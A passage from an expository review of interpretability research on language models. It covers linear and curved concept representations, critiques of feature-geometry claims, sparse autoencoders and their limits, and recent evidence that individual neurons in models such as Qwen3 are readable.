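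A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model ignores a property, though. *Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off A changes nothing, because B still carries the input, and the same is true in reverse. Someone who tested either one this way would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that the network does use A. The result can therefore depend on whether researchers delete a property or replace it with a different value. Othello-GPT restored discs in a similar way after edits to a single layer.

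It is easiest to show that a model uses what can be read from its vectors near the output. When Park and colleagues moved LLaMA-2's last hidden vector along a gender direction, only the output step remained, so the change could not have affected the answer by an unexpected route. The earlier a researcher intervenes, the more layers lie between the change and the answer, and the more explanations fit a successful edit.

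## Whether concepts are directions in the space, and what is left over

Most of the evidence that people can read and edit a model's vectors concerns directions, such as the one for gender in LLaMA-2 or those for each square in Othello-GPT. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from these cases, but it has several problems. Some of the reported geometry would appear in almost any large collection of vectors. Some concepts lie along curves. And when researchers try to write a whole vector as a sum of named directions, part of it is left over.

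### Right angles between made-up categories

Park and colleagues later extended their theory from pairs of words to categories. They reasoned that changing a text's subject from plants to animals shouldn't affect whether an animal in it is more likely to be a mammal or a bird. They inferred that the vector for "mammal" should equal the vector for "animal" plus a part perpendicular to it. They also predicted that categories at the same level, such as mammals, birds, fish and reptiles, form the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid. They found both patterns in the output vectors of Google's Gemma 2B. Sakata and colleagues note that the method handles only concepts that correspond to a single token.

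In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on other words. One set was emotions, including opposites such as joy and sadness, and another was five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. They reported the same right angles for both sets, and the nonsense categories also formed polytopes. The animal categories kept their geometry when they replaced Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

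They attribute this partly to whitening, a step in the original method that rescales the space until the output vectors vary equally in all directions. Whitening pushes the vectors towards right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates the effect with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, where all six vectors can be perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its members, "blegg" is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The difference is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with "blegg" is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. "Lant" is therefore "blegg" plus a perpendicular part, although neither word means anything. (The original example adds up the members instead of averaging them, which would give −2, but Park and colleagues' definition calls for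 the average here.)

The same happens with any category and any subset of it if the words' vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Gemma's vectors can't all be perpendicular, because it has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions. But random vectors in that many dimensions have cosines of about 0.02, which is close enough to perpendicular for the pattern to appear.

The polytopes are even less surprising. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a pyramid unless they lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, a handful of points almost never falls into such an arrangement by chance.

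One of the original authors replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the critique. The author conceded that the first experiments lacked baselines, but said that the critics' plot of joy and sadness didn't include an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, their cosine was 0.22, and the cosine between "sadness" and the difference of the two was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle.

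The reply also described new baselines, in which the right angles disappeared when the researchers paired each category with a random parent, so high dimensions alone don't explain them. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the right angles remained, as the blegg example predicts, because every child's words were still among its parent's words. To break this link, they estimated each category from its own random 70 per cent of the words. The right angles then disappeared with the shuffled vectors but remained with the real ones.

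A calculation with perpendicular vectors shows why this is a good test. Suppose a parent has *p* words and its child has half of them. The dot product of their averages is 1/*p*, the same as the parent's dot product with itself, so the parent is perpendicular to the child-minus-parent difference. Sampling 70 per cent of each leaves the first dot product at 1/*p* but raises the second to 1/(0.7*p*), and the cosine between the parent and the difference falls to about −0.24. Real animal words don't behave like this because they have something in common, so any large sample of them has nearly the same average.

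The new baselines support the finding of right angles, but not the finding of polytopes. A reader who repeated the experiment with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got polytopes, though smaller than those for animals. Golechha and colleagues also remained worried about steering, because subtracting sadness from a vector won't add joy if the two aren't roughly opposite. The original authors replied that their theory doesn't make joy and sadness opposites, since some contexts make both words more likely.

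Linear representation alone does not guarantee that different concepts have perpendicular directions. Garg and colleagues prove that the directions must be nearly perpendicular only if the vectors that write and read each concept all have lengths close to 1.

### A hierarchy that follows from word counts

Even if the hierarchy in Gemma's vectors is real, it may not show much about how the model works. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words occur together in text. Words a few steps apart in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, occur together more often than distant ones. The association falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps, *d*, and the fitted curve for organisms is 1.967 × e^(−1.235*d*).

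Among the words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", "flower" and "tree" are two steps apart, via "plant", while "flower" and "bird" are four steps apart, via "organism". The formula gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.17 at two steps and 0.014 at four. If an embedding reproduces these numbers as dot products, the vectors vary by 1.97 + 0.17 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.11 along the contrast between plants and animals, but by only 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80 along the contrast between bird and fish. The broadest division is therefore the most prominent, and Nava and Wyart prove that divisions become less prominent at each level down the tree.

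They tested the prediction on WordNet trees of 15 words, sampling up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma's output vectors matched it far better than vectors with shuffled labels did. They also applied Park and colleagues' test for right angles to vectors built only from the exponential formula, and the angles were again close to 90 degrees.

Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation may be useful to the model but that usefulness didn't produce it. Park and colleagues had cited an intervention as evidence that it has a functional role. Adding the plant-to-animal direction to Gemma's last hidden vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed those of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But the output step is a dot product, so these figures are dot products between that direction and differences of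 output vectors, and they measure the right angle again in different units. The second figure is also an average with a standard deviation of 1.2, and a change of that size multiplies or divides the odds by more than three.

### Relations that cannot be linear

The directions in word2vec came from relations such as singular to plural, and other relations may not have a direction. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, tested 40 relations in GloVe and two transformers, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. For each relation, they concatenated the vectors of the two words in each pair and looked for a matrix that maps related pairs to zero and every unrelated pair to a vector of length at least 1. The error is the average squared length of the vectors the matrix produces for related pairs.

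The error was zero in all three models for inflections, such as plurals, and for derived words, such as nouns made from verbs. The average error was between 0.45 and 0.47 for facts about the world, such as a country's language, and between 0.81 and 0.92 for relations of meaning, such as part to whole.

Much of this pattern would probably appear with random vectors. The researchers measured the error on the same pairs they used to fit the matrix. A relation that matches about 100 words one to one with 100 others has only 100 related pairs, while even GloVe's joined vectors have 600 entries. If the words' vectors are linearly independent, some matrix always sends every true pair to zero and every mismatched pair to a nonzero value.

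A single matrix can fail to capture a relation in which words have several partners, whatever the vectors are. For example, India is paired with both Hindi and English, and Britain with English. The joined vector for Britain–Hindi equals Britain–English plus India–Hindi minus India–English, so a matrix that sends those three pairs to zero must also send Britain–Hindi to zero, wrongly classifying Hindi as a language of Britain. This is a limit on what a single matrix can express. Measuring how well the models encode these relations would require a test on pairs held back from the fit.

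### Whether the vocabulary forms a smooth surface

If concepts don't all lie along straight lines, the next simplest possibility is that they lie on smooth curves and surfaces. Mathematicians call such shapes, in any number of dimensions, manifolds. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the token embeddings of four models form a manifold.

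Their test counts how many tokens lie within a given distance of a chosen token. Doubling the distance roughly doubles the count on a curve, quadruples it on a sheet, and multiplies it by 2^*d* in *d* dimensions. A graph of log count against log distance should therefore be a straight line with slope *d*, and a sharp change of slope is evidence against a smooth surface. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser structure, in which the slope can fall with distance but not rise. A thick rope fits this structure because it has three dimensions up close and one from further away.

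| Model | Tokens | Tokens that violate the smooth surface | Tokens that violate the looser structure (short / long distances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails. The significance threshold was also one in a thousand, which would produce about 50 failures by chance in the larger vocabularies and 32 in the smaller ones if applied to each token separately. Robinson and colleagues say their *p*-values account for the number of tests. The smallest *p*-value for GPT-2, about 3 in 100 million, would be unlikely to occur by chance even among 50,257 tokens. Some violations are therefore probably real, but the number of failures is not a reliable estimate of how many.

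The stronger evidence is that the slope varies widely from token to token. At short distances in GPT-2, a quarter of tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more, whereas a single smooth surface has the same dimension everywhere. Robinson and colleagues suggest that words with several meanings, such as "monitor", cause some of the irregularities. They also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable answers, but they left testing this to future work.

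The result counts against treating the whole vocabulary as one smooth surface, though smaller families of concepts, such as dates or quantities, may still form smooth curves within it. The result doesn't refute the linear representation hypothesis, because vectors that are sums of yes-or-no attributes sit at the corners of a box, and corners don't form a smooth surface either.

### Circles and curves

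The best-known curved concepts are the days of the week and the months of the year. In 2024 researchers found both arranged in circles inside language models, and found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. With the seven days evenly spaced, moving forward one day is a turn of 51.4 degrees, so the model can add two days by turning twice as far. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, the calculation would need a special rule for the end of the week.

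A circle is still easy to read with dot products, because it lies in a plane and two directions are enough to locate a point in it. But neither direction stands for a named concept, so the day is recorded in the combination of the two.

Curves can also be easier to read than straight lines. Suppose a model has to detect when it has written exactly 40 characters. If it stores the count along a line, any dot product rises or falls steadily with the count, so no single threshold separates 40 from both smaller and larger counts. If it spreads the counts from 0 to 100 around half a circle, at 1.8 degrees each, the dot product of the vectors for *n* and 40 is cos(1.8° × (*n* − 40)). The result is 1 at 40, about 0.95 at 30 and 50, and lower for counts further away. A neuron with the right threshold can therefore respond only near 40.

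In 2025 Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic found a curve of this sort in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was continuing text with lines of a fixed width, so its prediction depended on whether the next word would fit. It stored the number of characters in the current line along a curve that twists through several dimensions, and attention heads rotated the curve to compare this count with the line width. This is one of the clearest cases of a curved representation in use, because the researchers could describe part of the computation as well as the stored value.

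### How Llama represents a normal distribution

The days of the week have only seven values, but *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies a quantity that varies continuously, using the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The researchers gave the model lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution, such as "533, 460, 689, 432". Llama has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so they could compare its next-token probabilities directly with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two matched closely. The researchers call the model's estimate of the distribution a belief.

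They then varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. In both cases, the hidden vectors traced a smooth curve. When the mean of the numbers switched from 300 to 700 halfway through a list, the model's predicted mean moved quickly to the new value. Its predicted spread first grew, as if to cover both means, and took about 300 tokens to return to its earlier level.

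Linear probes could tell nine values of the mean apart with 87 per cent accuracy at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked only on nearby values and got worse with distance. Reading the mean along the whole curve took a set of probes, each covering one stretch, because no single direction worked everywhere. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate even when the representation is curved.

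To move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 towards 500, Sarfati and colleagues first used the standard steering method, adding half the difference between the average hidden vectors for 700 and 300. The predicted mean moved to 500, but the predicted spread became far too large. When they instead moved the hidden vector along a curve fitted through the averages for the intermediate means, the spread stayed close to 100. Steering with a straight line between two probes' directions also distorted the spread, but following the gradual change from probe to probe avoided this for means between about 300 and 500.

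Straight-line steering is compatible with the normal distribution itself. Averaging the log probabilities of two normal distributions with the same spread gives a third with that spread, halfway between them. The output step computes these logarithms, up to a constant, with dot products. Leaving normalisation aside, a model whose probabilities followed the formula exactly could therefore be steered in a straight line just before the output. The widening suggests that Llama's approximation departs from the formula somewhere, perhaps for numbers far from the mean, which rarely come up.

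An independent reproduction in May 2026 got the same curves and steering results. The original study also reported that the probes on either side of an intermediate mean accurately predict the probe for that mean. The reproduction found much weaker agreement between the predicted and actual probes, even with the original code.

### Whether curves are harder to read

Goodfire, the company where Sarfati works, has built a research programme around such shapes. In Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes five days after Sunday, and found a circle in both its hidden vectors and its output probabilities. Steering around the circle moved the most likely answer from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday and so on. Steering in a straight line sometimes made the model predict words that weren't days.

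The geometry of a circle explains why. If Monday is at 0 degrees and Thursday is at 154.3 degrees on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between them is in the right direction, between Tuesday and Wednesday, but only 0.22 from the centre. The dot products that distinguish one day from another shrink to about a fifth of their usual size, so unrelated influences can more easily determine the answer.

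The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. They searched, without using the circle, for changes to the hidden vectors that would make the output probabilities move smoothly from day to day. The changes they found followed nearly the same circle. This is better evidence than a plot of the vectors, because the search could have found another route.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) argues that shapes like these are the data structures of neural networks, and that nobody can fully understand a network's computations without them. The comparison is reasonable for the weekday circle and the character count, where researchers have evidence about how the model uses the shape. For many of the other shapes, researchers mainly have evidence that they exist.

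A concept represented by a curve can be just as readable as one represented by a direction. A researcher who knows that a curve represents the mean of a distribution can read the mean from a vector's position on the curve and change the mean by moving the vector along it. Curves take more work than directions because the researcher has to fit them from examples at many points.

Combining concepts is a more serious difficulty. Directions are convenient because they can be added, so if a vector is the sum of 20 concepts, a person can learn the 20 directions separately and then understand every combination. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the vectors for all combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding positions on the two separate curves, but the method failed. If two quantities interact like this, a researcher has to measure them together. With ten values each, two quantities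 have 100 combinations, and six have a million. Unless a simple rule describes the interaction, knowing each concept's shape separately won't be enough to read the vector.

So far the successful examples are mostly quantities or cycles that people already know how to order. Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that continuous scales are harder to find in ordinary language. Nobody can say in advance what the axes of a concept such as irony or guilt would be.

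### Writing a vector as a sum of dictionary entries

Probes and fitted curves also require researchers to know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find the directions without being told. It is a separate network with a large learned dictionary. Given a hidden vector h, it first computes a strength for every entry, then multiplies the entries by their strengths and adds them up:

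f = ReLU(Ah + a)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each dᵢ is a dictionary entry, a direction of length 1, and fᵢ is its strength in this vector. The number of entries, *m*, is usually many times the number of dimensions. Training adjusts A, a, b and all the entries to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers then collect the texts on which an entry is strongest and use them to label the entry, often with the help of another language model.

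As a side effect, the penalty shrinks the estimated strengths and removes weak entries. Suppose h consists of a single dictionary entry with strength *s*. The loss is (*s* − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = *s* − λ/2, or at zero if *s* is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 3 becomes 2.5 and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. A common later design removes the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries. This avoids the shrinkage but still discards weak entries, even if the model uses them.

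The penalty also favours entries that combine concepts. Suppose "mammal" is the animal direction plus a perpendicular part, each with length 1. The penalty is 2λ for two separate entries, but only 1.41λ for a single entry along the diagonal with strength √2. Training may therefore produce a mammal entry that already includes the animal direction, and the "animal" entry may stay at zero when the text is about a dog. A person who relied on the "animal" label would conclude that the model hadn't represented the dog as an animal.

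Curved concepts cause a different problem, because the labels of the dictionary entries that reconstruct them may not describe the concept. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The labels of the entries that reconstruct this curve refer to such things as words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", words related to absorption, and human evolutionary history. None of these labels mentions rhyme, though each may be right about the texts on which its entry is strong.

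Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) describes experiments with artificial data containing spheres, doughnuts and other shapes. Depending on how many entries it could use, a sparse autoencoder either covered a shape with separate entries for individual points or used a few shared entries as coordinates for the whole shape. In real models, the researchers found that entries fell between these two cases and covered overlapping regions. For example, one entry responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, at opposite ends of a curve for temperature.

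The company's remedy is to group dictionary entries whose activity is statistically related and then examine the space they span together. This recovered several recognisable curves from Llama 3.1 8B. It works better than reading entries one at a time, but the researchers doubt that processing a finished dictionary is the most efficient way to find curves, and they are designing new networks to find them. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a forum post, argues more generally that a list of entries leaves out where they lie relative to one another. Under the simplest version of superposition, any nearly perpendicular arrangement would do, so placing the weekdays in a circle would be no better than giving them seven random directions.

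### What the dictionary misses

Even a very large dictionary doesn't reproduce the original vectors exactly. In 2024 OpenAI trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's hidden vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions, its predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. That model would still be good, so the dictionary captures a great deal, but it misses most of what GPT-4 gained from the other 90 per cent of the computing.

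The size of the error doesn't show whether the missing part matters for a given purpose. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in 2025 by building detectors for chatbot requests that have a harmful purpose. They trained the detectors on one set of requests and tested them on different kinds, including attempts to trick the model into answering. One detector was an ordinary linear probe on the hidden vectors, and the others could use only a limited number of dictionary entries from a sparse autoencoder.

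The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector with a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples properly. A detector with about 20 entries fitted them and did well on similar requests, but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since entries that correspond to real concepts should make a detector less dependent on quirks of its training examples.

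The team also trained a linear probe on the reconstructed vectors, without limiting it to a few entries, and it too did worse than the probe on the original vectors. The autoencoder had therefore discarded some of the information about harmful purposes, and choosing better entries from the same dictionary could not recover it. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed about half of the gap, which suggests that part of the problem was a mismatch between the text used to build the dictionary and the text in the test. The team scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders after these results.

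Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar that year in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compared detectors built from dictionary entries with standard methods on 113 classification datasets. They looked especially at conditions where a good dictionary should help, such as few training examples, wrong labels or a change in the kind of text. The dictionary-based detectors did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage.

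These results are stronger evidence against the dictionaries than against the idea that concepts are directions. The DeepMind team's best detector was a single direction, so harmful purposes could be read linearly from the model's vectors, but the autoencoder didn't preserve all of that information. However, a probe can find only what someone has already thought of and collected labelled examples for. It can't show what else the vector contains, which is why researchers built dictionaries.

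## Whether single neurons are readable

Probes, curves and dictionaries all describe hidden vectors, which are the model's states. Neurons compute part of the change from one state to the next. A person who knows what a neuron responds to and what it adds to the residual stream knows a small rule, such as "if the text is about rivers, make words about water more likely". Readable neurons would therefore let people understand many of the model's steps as well as its states. Attention would still need a separate explanation, but in Llama 3.1 8B the feed-forward networks, which contain the neurons, hold about 70 per cent of the weights.

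There is also a mathematical reason to expect single neurons to be more readable than single entries of an embedding. As with word2vec, one could rotate every vector in the residual stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the output (ignoring normalisation). Rotating the neurons' values can change the output, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own value. Suppose two neurons have the values 1 and −1, and the function replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The model's calculation therefore depends on which axes the neurons use, though a person may still be unable to name what each neuron represents.

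### A neuron with two poles

The toy neuron in "The river bank" took one dot product and replaced a negative result with zero. Neurons in the Llama and Qwen models take two dot products of the hidden vector h, with learned vectors g and u, and combine them:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a third learned vector. SiLU hardly changes a large positive number and turns a large negative one into almost zero, so the first dot product, g · h, works like a gate. If g · h is 4 and u · h is −3, the activation a is −11.8. If g · h is −4 instead, a is only 0.2.

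When the gate is open, the sign of the second dot product decides whether the neuron adds w or subtracts it. The two cases can arise in quite different texts, so researchers describe them separately, as the neuron's two poles. Shone and Dunlap think of a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Park and colleagues applied such a vector by hand when they added a gender direction to LLaMA-2.

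### Why many researchers gave up on neurons

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, contains a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic, and researchers found that almost all the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer are polysemantic.

Neurons in language models looked even less readable. In 2023 Anthropic published interpretability scores, from 0 to 14, for the neurons of a small one-layer model. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year a project at OpenAI, started by Nick Cammarata, found about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

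Superposition seemed to explain these failures. A network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons could use one neuron for several unrelated concepts, if they seldom occur together. Many ways of grouping the concepts would work about equally well, so the grouping would be arbitrary and a person could learn little from it. Researchers would first have to separate the concepts, and they built sparse autoencoders to do that.

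A model can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, describes three other ways polysemantic neurons can arise. In the simplest, concepts have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. For example, two neurons could represent "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). Both neurons help represent both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

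Some researchers still start from the view that neurons are mixtures. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents a method that splits a neuron into readable parts using only its weights. If a neuron encodes one coherent concept, its weights give a few words in the vocabulary extreme scores and leave the rest near zero. Kurtosis measures how far such extremes dominate a set of numbers. It is 3 for a bell curve but 998 if ten words out of 10,000 score 1 and the others score 0. The method uses this pattern by rotating a neuron's weights in search of directions with high kurtosis. The pattern also implies that some neurons need no splitting, so the disagreement is partly about how many neurons are already readable.

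### Retraining an image network

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argued that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. He now blamed InceptionV1's confusing neurons on flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak tools for studying them. He kept the model's size and training data the same and retrained it with later improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

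He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has a neuron for each kind. If lack of space forced unrelated concepts together, the smallest networks should have had the most arbitrary neurons instead.

Cammarata proposes that the remaining polysemantic neurons arise through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron could mistake the combination for an accident. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives a similar explanation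 for the cat-and-car neuron, which Cammarata now thinks responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

Explanations like the V shape need a control, because a clever person can find something in common between almost any two things. One could mix contexts from different neurons and see how often the same judge finds a link between them. The "iy" example is stronger evidence because Cammarata followed neurons as they developed, and each offshoot appeared next to an existing one. But even when we know how a neuron came to respond to several things, later layers still need information besides its firing to distinguish "iy" from "do it yourself".

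Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that first led him and Chris Olah to propose superposition in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered it from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that fits this pattern. This removes an important piece of evidence for superposition among neurons, but it doesn't show that superposition never happens.

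*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary results from another image network, AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Explanations based on its neurons were less complete and harder for people to interpret than explanations based on the principal components of the neurons' joint activity. AlexNet predates the improvements that Cammarata credits, so his account can still explain these results, but only if readable neurons are a property of some architectures and not of networks in general.

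### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's claim about language models rests mainly on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| What a neuron's pole does | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each. With two poles per neuron, that makes about 3.3 million poles. If the estimate holds throughout the model, between 65,000 and 131,000 poles are not yet understood.

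Cammarata warns against taking the percentages too literally. They depend on the layer, on what counts as one job (similar idioms in two languages could count as one or two), and on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting weak activations adds related jobs to such neurons but, he says, rarely makes them illegible. When he looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97 per cent of poles were free of arbitrary mixtures.

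Some neurons' apparent extra functions were mistakes by the auditing tool. It looked only at the text before each activation, so it missed that the Titanic neuron often responded to contexts where the next word was "boat". Such mistakes make neurons look less readable than they are. The rise from 1.7 per cent in 2023 to about 90 per cent in 2026 therefore reflects better tools and looser definitions as well as different models, and the two figures don't show how much the neurons themselves have changed.

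A neuron's strong activations are easier to interpret, but an audit that concentrates on them may miss most of what the neuron does. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 whenever a text mentions Colorado, and of 2 in a mix of unrelated contexts that are together 50 times as common. Its strongest examples will all be about Colorado, but its activations in the other contexts will add up to ten times as much. Experiments are needed to determine whether those weak activations affect the model's output.

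### Switching off the weak activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay that he co-authored. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total, and the researchers kept only the 320 with the strongest activations. Setting the other 92.2 per cent to zero raised the loss by the 2.9 per cent that Goodfire cites as evidence of sparse neurons.

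In this model, the confusing mix of weak activations contributes little to the average prediction. The result doesn't show that a person can interpret the strong ones, since a neuron could be inactive most of the time and still make no sense when it fires. An average can also hide large losses on rare but important texts.

As inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the percentage makes the model look sparser than it is, because the model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When the shared expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons. inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together and reached the same 2.9 per cent with 12 per cent of them. Models without experts needed a larger share, such as 21.5 per cent in the largest Gemma 3, and the number of neurons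 needed per token rose with model size.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. It sends similar tokens to the same expert, so that expert's neurons process only a narrow range of text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai ignored the router and grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm. Neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, which suggests that grouping similar tokens accounts for much of their selectivity. This may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

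Independently of Goodfire, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the entries of sparse autoencoders do. If so, an explanation that uses neurons needs no more parts than one that uses a learned dictionary.

### Testing the descriptions

A description of a neuron is useful only if it predicts something, so Tigges and colleagues had AI agents study neurons, describe them, and test the descriptions in several ways.

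In the detection test, a language model read a description of a neuron and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text. This shows that descriptions usually get the subject right, but random text is easy to rule out. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "American states" would do nearly as well as "Colorado", because few random passages mention any state. Passages about Utah would be a harder test, because they fit the description "American states" but would not make the neuron fire.

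A detector can also be highly accurate and still raise many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of the passages where it fires and 95 per cent of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the detector will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than one in 50 of its flags will be correct.

A second test, simulation, measures how much of a neuron's effect the description captures. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. They then filled in values that a language model predicted from the description, token by token, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, the predicted values repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

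Most of that score could come from knowing when the neuron fires rather than how strongly. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the error, and a neuron's strong activations average 10 with a standard deviation of 5. Switching the neuron off then causes damage proportional to 10² + 5², or 125. Using 10 every time it fires reduces that to 5², or 25, which repairs 80 per cent of the damage without predicting any differences in strength. Getting the timing right for individual tokens is still an achievement, and harder than recognising the subject of a passage. But the score tests neurons one at a time, so it doesn't measure how well a model would work if descriptions replaced thousands of them at once.

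The agents also used the descriptions to write new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description captures something that drives the neuron, though perhaps not everything that does.

Tigges and colleagues allow for neurons with more than one meaning. They group a neuron's activations into modes according to which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons they affect. Most neurons have a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect, while others have a few. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The researchers' descriptions are most accurate for the strongest activations, in roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of a neuron's range of values, where neurons also have most of their influence.

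The choice of texts could make these results look better or worse. testingthewaters would like to see the methods tried on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The same post suggests checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The description "fires on Colorado" may fail this test even if it is correct, since anyone can see that the prompt mentions Colorado.

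### Reading what a neuron writes

Most descriptions of neurons start from the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. They used the J-lens to translate each neuron's output into the words it makes more likely.

A description of a neuron based on the texts that activate it can miss what the neuron adds. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, the author is John, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description based on the texts that activate this neuron didn't mention John.

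A neuron's formula allows its output to be simpler than its input. Many different texts can open the gate, but the neuron can only add or subtract the same vector w, in larger or smaller amounts. A neuron with many triggers can therefore still have one effect, unless w is itself a mixture of unrelated concepts, such as "John" plus "volcano". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled.

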